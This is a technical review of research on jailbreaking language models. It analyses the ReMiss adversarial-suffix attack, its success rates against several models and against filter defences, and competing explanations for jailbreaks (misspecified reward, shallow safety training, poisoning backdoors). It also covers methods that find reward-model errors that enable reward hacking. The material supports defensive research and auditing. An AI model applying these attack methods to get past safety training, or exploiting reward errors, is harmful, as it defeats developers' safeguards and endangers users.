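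Extra attempts also help less on Llama-2-7B-chat than they would if attempts were independent. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed on 39% of the instructions. The actual figure is 10.6%, so the successes cluster on a few instructions, and repeated attempts by the same generator fail on the rest. On Vicuna-7B, ten attempts raise ReMiss's success rate from 49.0% to 98.1%, close to the rate expected from independent attempts.

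Each ReMiss figure comes from a single training run and could change noticeably in a second run. The published AdvPrompter figures for the four older targets are averages of three runs. When Xie and colleagues reran AdvPrompter, its ASR@10 was 74.0% instead of 87.5% on Vicuna-7B, and 3.8% instead of 7.7% on Llama-2-7B-chat. They used the higher, published figures in their main comparison, which was fair to the baseline. But the 13.5-point difference between the two AdvPrompter results on Vicuna-7B is larger than ReMiss's 10.6-point lead on that model. ReMiss's 27-point lead on Vicuna-13B and 34-point single-attempt lead on Mistral-7B are much less likely to be due to chance.

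### New instructions, closed models and filters

AdvBench's test instructions resemble its training instructions, so Xie and colleagues also used 320 prompts from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark designed to make attacks and defences easier to compare. Its first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), its harmful requests include some that depend on supplied context and some that ask for copyrighted material. With ten attempts, ReMiss succeeded on 93.4% of the prompts against Vicuna-13B, and AdvPrompter on 69.7%. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the rates were 37.2% and 31.5%.

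Both generators were trained on AdvBench, yet both did several times better on HarmBench against Llama-2-7B-chat. The most likely reason is that the model doesn't refuse some HarmBench requests, such as those for copyrighted text, even without a suffix. If so, keyword matching would count those requests as successful attacks. Comparing these results with the success rate on the unaltered prompts would show how much the suffixes add.

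Xie and colleagues tested the closed GPT models with suffixes written for Vicuna-7B. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, at least one of ten suffixes worked for every instruction. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, ReMiss succeeded on 22.1% of instructions (23 of 104) with one attempt, compared with 3.1% for AdvPrompter. No whole number out of 104 gives 3.1%, so the baseline may come from several runs or a different set-up. For example, Paulus and colleagues used suffixes written for Vicuna-13B in their transfer tests. The difference is large, but the sevenfold ratio is therefore only approximate. Nobody could compute a reward gap on GPT-4 itself, so these successes show that the suffixes transfer but not that GPT-4's reward ranked the answers wrongly.

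A perplexity filter would do little against ReMiss, whose suffixes have an average perplexity of between 17 and 71, depending on the target model, compared with more than 90,000 for GCG. The suffixes can still be hard to read, however. GPT-4 rated the readability of instructions with ReMiss suffixes at 59 out of 100 for Vicuna-7B but only 24 for Llama-2-7B-chat. Those with AdvPrompter suffixes scored 44 and 7 for the same two models.

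A system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places before the user's message, helped more. When Xie and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat an older system prompt that stresses safety, ReMiss's ASR@10 was 5.8% (six instructions), compared with 10.6% in the main results. But Meta, the model's developer, had already withdrawn that prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

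The third defence was LlamaGuard, used as a filter to block prompts it classified as unsafe. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the filter made jailbreaking much harder for both generators, though ReMiss still succeeded more often. The drop in success makes sense because a natural-sounding suffix does not hide a plainly harmful instruction from a classifier that evaluates meaning. Neither generator had been trained against the filter, so an attacker who included its output in the search would probably do better.

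### What the comparison with AdvPrompter isolates

Xie and colleagues argue that ReMiss and AdvPrompter use the same optimisation procedure, so the difference in their results must come from the objective. This is a good design, and the two setups do match in many respects. Both start the generator from Llama-2-7B, train it for the same number of passes on the same instructions, and use the same keyword test. ReMiss's code also builds on AdvPrompter's.

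The two methods don't match exactly, though. In AdvPrompter's published algorithm, the generator being trained proposes the candidate tokens, so the proposals improve during training. ReMiss takes its candidates from the fixed reference model. ReMiss also used more computing power, about 21 hours on two Nvidia H100 chips for a target model with 7 billion parameters. AdvPrompter took about 16 hours on two A100s, which are older and slower. These differences may not matter much, but no experiment shows that they don't.

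The objectives differ in several ways at once. ReMiss adds the harmless response, the reference correction and the large weight on the target's terms. AdvPrompter uses a target loss in which the first token of the harmful response counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on, because a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue. In a 20-token response, the first token has 28% of the total weight, compared with 5% under equal weighting. This partly corrects the first-token problem of plain target loss, which makes AdvPrompter a stronger baseline.

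The results support the claim that ReMiss's full objective finds more jailbreaks than target loss on most of these models, but they don't show which part of the objective is responsible. The harmless response is the most plausible candidate, since lowering its probability directly attacks the refusal and the weight doesn't reduce its influence. To test this, one could run the search with the harmless response but without the reference correction, keeping the weight, the readability penalty and the source of candidates unchanged. A run with α set to 1 would show how well an attack on the plain reward gap works. If that run did badly, the success of ReMiss would be weaker evidence for the theory behind it.

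### What an auditor gains

An auditor can use the gap without settling this question. The gap predicts success better than target loss does, at least on Vicuna-13B, so an auditor with thousands of candidate prompts can rank them by it and review the answers to those most likely to succeed, either herself or with an expensive judge model. She has to compute four probabilities for each prompt instead of one.

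ReMiss also found several kinds of failure without being given examples. Xie and colleagues describe suffixes that ask for a translation, present the request as a text to continue, or leave a blank for the model to fill in. Knowing these kinds is more useful to a developer than a success rate alone, because each suggests a type of prompt that the safety training covered poorly. The translation results should be interpreted with care, because these suffixes make an English refusal improbable in any model, and a fiftieth of the reference correction hardly offsets that. Recomputing the plain gap with both responses translated would show whether the ranking is wrong.

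A low success rate is much harder to interpret than a high one, because the attack may have missed failures. On AdvBench's test instructions, ReMiss succeeded against Llama-2-7B-chat about 11% of the time, while the warm-started AdvPrompter succeeded on nearly half. Attacks optimised for one instruction at a time can also find failures that a generator misses. On the training instructions for the same model, GCG with a suffix tailored to each instruction succeeded 23.7% of the time with one attempt, compared with 13.1% for ReMiss. An auditor should therefore run several attacks and treat even their combined success rate as a lower bound on the model's failures.

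## Does a successful jailbreak show that the reward was wrong?

The evidence from Xie and colleagues supports the claim that a misspecified reward can cause jailbreaks, but not their stronger claim that it is "the primary cause" of language models' vulnerability to adversarial attacks. A jailbreak can also succeed against a model whose reward ranked the answers correctly, and the reward gap is often not enough to distinguish the two cases.

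If the reward is wrong, the developer has to fix it before training further, because more training against it may bring the failure back. If the reward is right, a better reward model won't help much, and the developer has to change how the policy learns from it.

### The case for blaming the reward

Poisoning experiments are the best evidence that errors in preference data can cause jailbreaks, because they change the data directly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attackers altered some of the preference data, and the trained policy then misbehaved whenever a trigger appeared. Xie and colleagues suggest thinking of ordinary jailbreaks as backdoors that arose naturally, from accidental errors in the preference data instead of deliberate poisoning.

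The analogy is imperfect because poisoned labels all concern the same trigger, whereas random labelling mistakes are uncoordinated and seldom reverse a ranking. Natural errors would have the same effect only if they were systematic, for example if annotators regularly preferred a confident, compliant answer to a refusal.

Reward models do make systematic errors. Xie and colleagues cite accuracies below 80% on pairs of responses that differ only subtly. That figure probably overstates the problem for jailbreaks, since a refusal and a detailed harmful answer are easy to tell apart. The results of Wu and colleagues are more relevant. When they altered test items without changing the meaning, a reward model ranked more of the safety pairs incorrectly.

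On Vicuna-13B, prompts with a negative reward gap almost always produced a jailbreak. This would strongly support the theory if the gap measured the reward used in training.

### Whose reward does the gap measure?

Any fine-tuned model is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, whether it was trained on a bad reward or learned poorly from a good one.

Vicuna is an awkward example for the theory. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. They used supervised learning, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, so there was no training reward to rank the answers wrongly. Xie and colleagues can reply that Vicuna still has an implicit reward. But then "the reward was wrong at this prompt" only means that fine-tuning favoured the harmful answer there, which describes the failure without explaining it.

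*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that supports the same point. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for six gradient steps raised the share of harmful instructions it complied with from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's implicit reward, measured against the original Llama 2, must have changed a great deal in those six steps, even though the reward models Meta had used to train the chat model stayed the same.

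Even when a developer does use a reward, it may have had no direct influence on how the policy responds to the jailbreak prompt. The training objective is an average over the training prompts, so the policy's behaviour on any other prompt depends on how the network generalises from them. Adversarial suffixes are unusual strings, so most prompts that contain them will be outside the training set.

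Suppose a reward model scores a refusal two points above a harmful answer, both for a plain instruction and for the same instruction with a suffix. With β at 1, the ideal policy has a reward gap of 2 on both. The real policy trains only on plain instructions and reaches a gap of 2 on those, but what it learned transfers badly to the instruction with the suffix, where the gap is −0.3. An auditor who sees only the policy would conclude that the reward slightly favours the harmful answer there. In fact the reward favours the refusal by two points, but training never used that preference because it didn't include instructions with the suffix.

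A mismatched reference model adds a further error. Xie and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the reference even for Mistral-7B, which a different company trained from scratch, so the gap for Mistral includes every difference between the two models.

### Two cases where the gap gives the wrong verdict

Even if the policy is the exact optimum for its training reward at a prompt, so that the gap has the same sign as the difference in reward, the reference model's preference can outweigh it. The harmful answer is more likely than the harmless one exactly when

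ReGap(x) < log( π_ref(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) )

The right-hand side is the reference model's own preference for the harmful answer. The two cases below use invented probabilities.

| Case | Reference, harmless | Reference, harmful | Policy, harmless | Policy, harmful | Reward gap | Gap at which the answers tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.98 | +2.08 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.83 | −4.38 |

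In case A, training doubled the probability of the harmless answer and cut that of the harmful one by a quarter. The reward ranks the answers correctly, but the harmful answer is still three times as likely as the harmless one. It was eight times as likely under the reference model, and a gap of 0.98 is too small to overcome that. If β was 1, lowering it to 0.4 with the same reward would raise the gap to 2.45 and make the harmless answer about 1.45 times as likely as the harmful one. A developer could therefore fix this jailbreak without changing the reward.

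Xie and colleagues define misspecification by the ranking alone, though a defender of the theory could reasonably also call a reward wrong if it favours the harmless answer too weakly. The paper also counts gaps close to zero as a warning sign, which would catch some cases like A. No fixed cut-off would catch them all, because the gap needed for a safe answer changes with the reference model's preference.

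In case B, the reward ranks the answers wrongly and training doubles the probability of the harmful answer, but the harmless answer is still 35 times as likely. Someone who samples ten answers has an 18% chance of seeing the harmful one at least once, up from about 10% under the reference model. This increase is a real harm from the bad reward, but a test that checks only the model's most likely answer would miss it.

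Llama-2-7B-chat may provide real examples of case A. All the reward gaps that Xie and colleagues plotted for it were positive, which they take as a sign of robustness, yet attacks succeeded on five of the 104 test instructions with one attempt and on 11 with ten attempts.

Whether these results conflict depends on which suffixes Xie and colleagues plotted, and they do not specify how many they plotted for each instruction. If they plotted all ten, at least 11 successful prompts had positive gaps. If they plotted only the suffixes from the single-attempt test, five did. If they drew a new suffix for each instruction, we would expect about five successes among the plotted prompts, but there could be fewer by chance.

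Two other explanations are possible. Keyword matching may have counted some harmless answers as successes, but this can't explain all of them, because Xie and colleagues also report successes on this model when LlamaGuard is the judge. The model may also have given a different harmful answer from the one in the dataset. The gap compares one fixed pair of responses, and the reward could rank that pair correctly while overrating the answer the model gave. Recomputing the gap with the model's own answers would show whether this happened.

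### How far implicit and explicit rewards disagree

Direct preference optimisation is the best case for inferring a reward from a policy, because the method fits the implicit reward directly to the preference comparisons. If implicit rewards closely matched explicit ones in this case, the objection above would be somewhat weaker.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from three instruction-tuned models with two to seven billion parameters and trained each both as an explicit reward model and as a policy with an implicit reward, using one of three preference datasets. The explicit reward was more accurate in only 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but it was more accurate more than 90% of the time on five other datasets. On those datasets, the implicit reward's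 accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

These differences are modest and come from ordinary preference data. One of the team's controlled tests is more relevant to jailbreaks because it changed the prompts between training and testing. The team trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, and the implicit reward again did worse. But news articles are still much closer to ordinary training data than an optimised suffix is.

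*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, by Razin, Lin and colleagues, reports a larger disagreement between explicit and implicit rewards. They took prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement, and wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree. Both kinds of reward learned to prefer agreement and ranked the original responses perfectly. When the team paraphrased the responses, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones had an accuracy of about 2%.

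An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Once the wording changed, the implicit reward consistently scored disagreement higher than agreement, even though the labels were all correct and an explicit reward trained on them made no mistakes. A negative reward gap can therefore appear without any error in the preferences.

The reason is that an explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit reward is a sum over individual tokens. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so an explicit reward model tends to score them similarly. But training that makes the token "yes" more likely at some position must make other tokens less likely there, possibly including "certainly". A good answer's implicit reward can therefore fall because its wording differs from that of the good answers in the training data. In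 a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at chance however long training lasts.

They also tested six models with one to eight billion parameters on more realistic data. The table gives average accuracy. A wording shift means paraphrased or translated responses for the chat data and a different test for the mathematics data. A subject shift means moving to another field, such as from chat to mathematics or code.

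| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Wording shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Subject shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Wording shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Subject shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward isn't always worse than the explicit one. When models trained on chat data judged mathematics and code, the implicit reward was almost ten points more accurate, which differs from the pattern Lin and colleagues found. For the question about jailbreaks, the frequent differences between the two rewards matter more than which one is better, because an auditor who finds an error in the implicit reward can't assume that the explicit reward has the same error.

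A proof by Im and Li, cited by Razin and colleagues, is more encouraging for the reward gap. It shows that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses are the ones used in training. The gap's two responses stay fixed while the prompt changes. The harmless one is usually a stock refusal, which the target model has probably seen many times in training. The harmful one comes from AdvBench, and there is less reason to think the model has trained on it.

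Finally, Razin and colleagues show that a model's implicit reward can be correct even when its behaviour fails completely. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such cycles are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, yet the same models never generated a correct cycle. The mathematics is the same as in case A. For the implicit reward to favour correct answers by a margin δ, the policy needs to make them at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as the reference model did. If the reference model gave correct answers a probability of one in a million and the factor is 100, their probability under the policy is still only one in 10,000.

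### When objectives compete or safety training doesn't transfer

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two other explanations for successful jailbreaks a year before the reward account. The first, competing objectives, is that safety conflicts with something else the model learned to do, such as follow instructions or continue text plausibly. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered.

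They used both ideas to design attacks and tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the main comparison, they used 32 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand. To test competing objectives, they told the model how to begin its answer. An opening that implied consent worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. Instructions that ruled out typical refusals worked on 25%, and the reverse instructions worked on none. With 32 requests, 22% is only seven successes, and the opening that implied consent worked on none of the requests to Claude. Still, the controls make it unlikely that just any added instruction would have had the same effect.

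The evidence for mismatched generalisation comes from encoded requests. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and another 91% of its outcomes were unclear, mostly because it couldn't read the request. GPT-4's greater ability let it answer requests that its safety training hadn't adequately covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from attacks that combine techniques a model resists individually.

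Some forms of these explanations are compatible with the reward account. Developers often train with a single reward that covers both helpfulness and safety. If that reward adds more for following instructions than it subtracts for harm when scoring a harmful answer, the ranking is wrong and Xie and colleagues are right. A reward model trained without encoded requests may also score the answers to them incorrectly. Xie and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data as one cause of misspecification.

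Other forms leave the reward blameless. Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, which adds two further terms to the reward:

reward − β · (distance from the reference model) + γ · (fit to ordinary text)

Ordinary text rarely continues an enthusiastic agreement with a refusal. Suppose that after such an opening, the reference model assigns the harmful continuation 1,000 times the probability of a refusal. Even without the third term, the reward has to favour the refusal by 6.9β to make the two equally likely. If it favours the refusal by less than that, it ranks the two correctly, but the harmful continuation is still more likely, as in case A.

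Mismatched generalisation can also occur in the policy alone. The reward model might score encoded answers correctly, but the policy won't learn from those scores if no training prompt contains an encoded request. Wei and colleagues could not check whether the reward model or the policy caused the failures, because the models they attacked were closed. They describe their confirmation of both explanations as indirect.

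### When safety training changes only the first words

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly teaches a model how to start its answer, an explanation that depends even less on the reward. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-chat began with one of two stock refusals 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers made the base model start with a short refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

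To test whether aligned models take this shortcut, the team measured how much the predictions of aligned and base models differed at each token of the same harmful answers. For both Llama and Gemma, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than over later ones. This implies that supplying the beginning of a harmful answer should bypass most of the safety training. The team confirmed this by supplying progressively longer beginnings, which raised the aligned models' rate of harmful answers from near zero to more than 50%.

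A jailbreak can succeed even when the reward is correct. In reinforcement learning, the reward scores only answers that the policy itself generates. Once the policy has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely gets far into a harmful answer, so the reward almost never penalises one. Even a reward model that ranks every harmful continuation last may therefore have little effect on what the policy does after a harmful opening.

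This account also predicts the success of the reward gap as a measure. The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens:

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = sum over t of log( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) )

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. If training changed only the first token's probabilities, only the first term differs from zero. Suppose the probabilities of opening with a refusal word and an agreeing word are 90% and 5% for the policy, and 10% and 50% for the reference model. The gap is log 9 − log 0.1 = 4.50. If a suffix changes the policy's figures to 5% and 80% but not the reference model's, the gap falls to −1.16. The gap changes with the opening word, which in such a model largely determines whether the attack works. An AUROC of 0.97 is therefore about what we would expect from shallow safety training, whatever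 the reward was.

Later work has looked for the cause in the learning process. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that the training signal is weaker at later tokens in supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result. A model that has begun to refuse will usually keep refusing, so the later tokens are already predictable and training hardly changes them. Part of the proof doesn't depend on the training objective, so correcting the reward alone might not remove the weakness.

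*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages reduced the probability of unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard direct preference optimisation. The effect also extended deeper into the response, with the average reduction at positions 20 to 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models were also better at resisting harmful openings supplied to them. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals often made models more robust.

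Some evidence also suggests that a model can represent an answer as harmful internally and still write it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and examined the network's internal state at that point. A linear classifier on that state could separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation improved as the answer went on. An explicit reward model is also a linear function of a network's internal state, so one built from the same network might detect a harmful answer while the policy continues to write it.

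The evidence for shallow alignment is also limited. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings, and warns against extending it to others. Most of Qi's measurements come from two model families of 2023 and 2024, but the weakness extends beyond them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested commercial models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still calls it a safety risk to offer features that let users write the start of an answer.

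### Scoring jailbreaks with the original reward

To separate these explanations, researchers could fit a reward model to human comparisons, save it, and train a policy against it from a known reference model. They would then attack the policy with several methods, including some that don't use the reward gap, and have people confirm which answers are harmful. For every successful prompt, they would use the saved reward model to score the policy's harmful answer and a refusal, both as responses to the full adversarial prompt.

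The reward was misspecified at a jailbreak prompt if the harmful answer scores higher than the refusal. If the refusal scores higher, the cause lies elsewhere, and researchers could help find the cause by giving separate copies of the policy different kinds of extra training and testing each copy on new attacks.

| Saved reward's ranking | Change that stops similar attacks | Explanation it supports |
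|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer higher | Correcting the reward, then retraining the policy | Reward misspecification |
| Refusal higher | Same reward, with more varied training prompts | Mismatched generalisation in the policy |
| Refusal higher | Same reward, with a weaker penalty for leaving the reference model | Competing objectives |
| Refusal higher | Same reward, with some training answers started from harmful text | Shallow safety training |

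The experiment would probably find different causes for different prompts. A wrong ranking wouldn't be conclusive by itself, because the reward could be wrong at a prompt that never influenced training. That is why the first row requires the correction to work. Researchers could also test how reliable the reward gap is by comparing its sign with the saved reward's ranking on every prompt.

A second version could use a reward that is correct by construction. The policy might have to keep a code word secret, with a program that deducts points whenever the exact word appears in an answer. The program penalizes every exact disclosure, so a prompt that extracts the word must have succeeded for a reason other than a misspecified reward. Disguised disclosures, such as the word spelled backwards, wouldn't count, because the program would miss them and the reward would be wrong. Even one reliable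 success would show that jailbreaks don't require a misspecified reward, but only the version with a learned reward could estimate how often ordinary jailbreaks have other causes.

Developers who have kept their reward models could do the scoring step now, using jailbreaks they have already collected. It takes two reward scores per prompt and no new training.

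## How are errors in a reward model found and trained away?

A developer with access to its reward model can search directly for responses whose scores are too high or too low, instead of inferring errors from the policy. It can then train a new reward model on corrected comparisons. The methods below mostly keep the prompt fixed and vary the response.

A high score is an error only if the response is bad. Asking people to judge every candidate response would be slow and expensive, so each method uses a substitute for their judgement, and the quality of that substitute limits how well the reward model can be corrected.

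### Training a policy to find overrated responses

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, uses another reward model, the checking model, as the substitute. It trains a language model, the adversarial policy, to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and the checking model scores low. Both models' scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

With R₁ for the target reward model and R₂ for the checking model, the adversarial policy's reward is

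R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R_adv(x, y) = R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the average score that the target reward model gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. The weight λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. C is a constant large enough to make responses below the threshold unattractive. The table shows three invented responses, with λ at 10, T at 0 and C at 25.

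| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Plain difference, R₁ − R₂ | Adv-RM reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High on both | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −10.0 |
| High on the target only | 1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| Low on both | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.5 | −25.5 |

The plain difference is largest for the response that both models score highly, which is probably a good one. Multiplying the checking model's score by 10 puts that response far below the one that only the target reward model overrates. Without the threshold, the response that scores low on both models would earn 29.5, the highest reward in the table, even though the target reward model scores it correctly.

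Removing the unequal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero. The paper's appendix gives C as −25, but the formula as printed would then add 25 to the reward of a response below the threshold. The low-scoring response in the table would receive 24.5, more than the genuine error. Presumably Bukharin and colleagues subtracted 25.

After training, a filter keeps only responses that score above the threshold and have an R₁ − λR₂ value at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Without this filter, the success rate was 73%.

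### When disagreement is a sign of poor quality

Using a checking model makes sense only if disagreement between reward models indicates a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in a synthetic setting, where a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. They trained two smaller reward models on its preferences, using the same data in a different order for each. They then compared how much the two smaller models disagreed about a response with the score the large model gave it, called the gold score.

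For ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so disagreement was almost useless as a sign of quality. For responses from the adversarial policy, it was −0.70.

Small disagreements probably come mostly from chance differences in training. Two models may score an ordinary response 0.3 and 0.6 without either being far wrong. A large disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to score such a response, so at least one score is unreliable. The adversarial policy also selects responses that R₁ scores highly, so a large disagreement on them means that R₂'s score is very low. Since R₂ was also trained on the gold preferences, its very low scores are often correct.

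Some of the change is expected, because the disagreements cover a wider range. But if quality fell along the same straight line in both sets, with equal scatter around it, the disagreements would have to be about 20 times as spread out to move the correlation from −0.05 to −0.70. It seems more likely that the relationship between disagreement and quality is different for extreme responses.

A common defence against reward hacking is to train several reward models and deduct points from responses on which they disagree. On ordinary responses, the deduction is mostly noise. Adv-RM avoids this problem by using disagreement only to select extreme cases for retraining.

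### How often the attack succeeds

In the synthetic setting, an attack succeeds if the target reward model and the gold score rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. A stricter test requires the bad response to score above average on the target reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold score, which is the bottom 2.5% if gold scores follow a bell curve. The table gives success rates on test prompts.

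| Method | Opposite rankings | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Policy trained too long on the target reward | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| StyleAdv, which rewrites the response in another style | 0% | 0% |

The policy trained too long is the most informative comparison because it resembles ordinary reward hacking. Bukharin and colleagues trained it for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, yet its responses were often still good, with quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM therefore finds much worse errors than that amount of ordinary training does. Fixing those errors may not fix the milder ones that a policy actually exploits, so the retrained reward model also has to be tested in reinforcement learning.

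The team then attacked three leading public reward models. They summarise the success rate as over 80%, but it varied by model and judge.

| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The human figures come from four annotators and about 50 pairs per method, so the standard error is five or six points for the two Nemotron models. Llama 405B's 24% stands out. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses can also fool language-model judges, and the human figure for the same reward model supports this. The baselines did much worse with human judges, succeeding between 13% and 24% of the time.

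Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text, while the larger Nemotron model rewarded text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, so a fixed list of known tricks would miss many of these errors.

### Retraining on the errors

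To correct an error, Adv-RM pairs the adversarial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labels the ordinary one as better. It uses only ordinary responses with above-average scores, so that the preferred response isn't a poor one. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. They then attacked the new model and added the errors they found to the training data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

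That means the same search could no longer find errors, though some may remain. The team got a more useful result by training policies on the repaired reward model. On real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. Elsewhere in the paper, the team rounds this to three times.

In the synthetic setting, repairing the reward model only slightly improved the best policy from each run. The main benefit was that performance didn't collapse later in training, so a developer who can tell when to stop gains much less from the repair. In practice, developers have no gold score for detecting when reward hacking has begun, so the protection against collapse is valuable. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so this standard benchmark would not have revealed the improvement.

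Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are so similar to one another that the reward model overfits to them. A policy trained to attack tends to repeat whatever works, as Perez and colleagues' questioning model did.

Two rounds of Adv-RM also triple the compute needed for training, from 224 GPU-hours to 672. A conventional run uses 32 GPU-hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 224 because it requires training another adversarial policy and another reward model.

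### Good responses with scores that are too low

Adv-RM looks only for bad responses with high scores. A reward model can also underrate good responses, which pushes the policy away from useful behaviour. REFORM, which Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, looks for both kinds of error and needs no checking model.

To find a response that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, REFORM takes the policy's five most likely next tokens, uses the reward model to score the unfinished response with each one added, and chooses a token that keeps the score low. Because every token comes from this policy's top choices, the result should be the sort of answer people prefer, but with an unusually low score.

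REFORM finds overrated responses in the opposite way. A policy trained on reversed preference labels proposes tokens for a bad answer, and REFORM chooses those that keep the reward model's score high.

The search also includes a term for fluency, to prevent it from producing nonsense. For underrated responses, the paper says to choose the token that minimises

r(x, partial response) + α · log π(token)

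The log probability term in this formula has the wrong sign. The formula selects the token with the lowest sum, and unlikely tokens have large negative log probabilities, so adding the term favours them. Suppose two tokens both lead to a score of 1.0, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01. With α at 1, the sum is 0.31 for the likely token and −3.61 for the unlikely one, so the formula selects the unlikely one. Subtracting the log probability would give 1.69 and 5.61 and select the likely token, as intended. The formula for overrated responses is correct because it maximises the sum.

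This may be only a printing error. If the experiments used the printed formula, the limit of five candidate tokens would have reduced the error's effect. The examples of underrated responses contain many misspellings and stray capitals, but a search for low scores could produce those even if the formula had the right sign. The released code would show which version the team ran.

### What REFORM's retraining changes

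In REFORM, Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest training loss, which are the ones the reward model ranks most confidently. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and others had found that such pairs have an especially strong influence on what a reward model learns. For each pair, REFORM generates a variant of the preferred response and a variant of the rejected one. It keeps a variant only if the reward model ranks the resulting pair incorrectly, then adds that pair to the training data with the correct label and trains a new reward model from scratch.

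For the Anthropic Helpful–Harmless data, the training set grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Keeping both variants of every selected pair would give that increase, but the search did not always find an error, particularly for rejected responses. The reported size may therefore include variants that were later filtered out, in which case the new reward model was trained on even less extra data. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts, used about 340,000 pairs.

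The team tested the new reward models by making the preferred response in each test pair needlessly long, or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling its harmful words. They measured how much the share of correctly ranked pairs fell. On average it fell less with REFORM than with conventional training or RRM, but REFORM did slightly worse with capital letters. In the conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average across models that include Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B. If that means the loss of accuracy shrank by 35% to 45%, a fall of 20% would become one of 11% to 13%.

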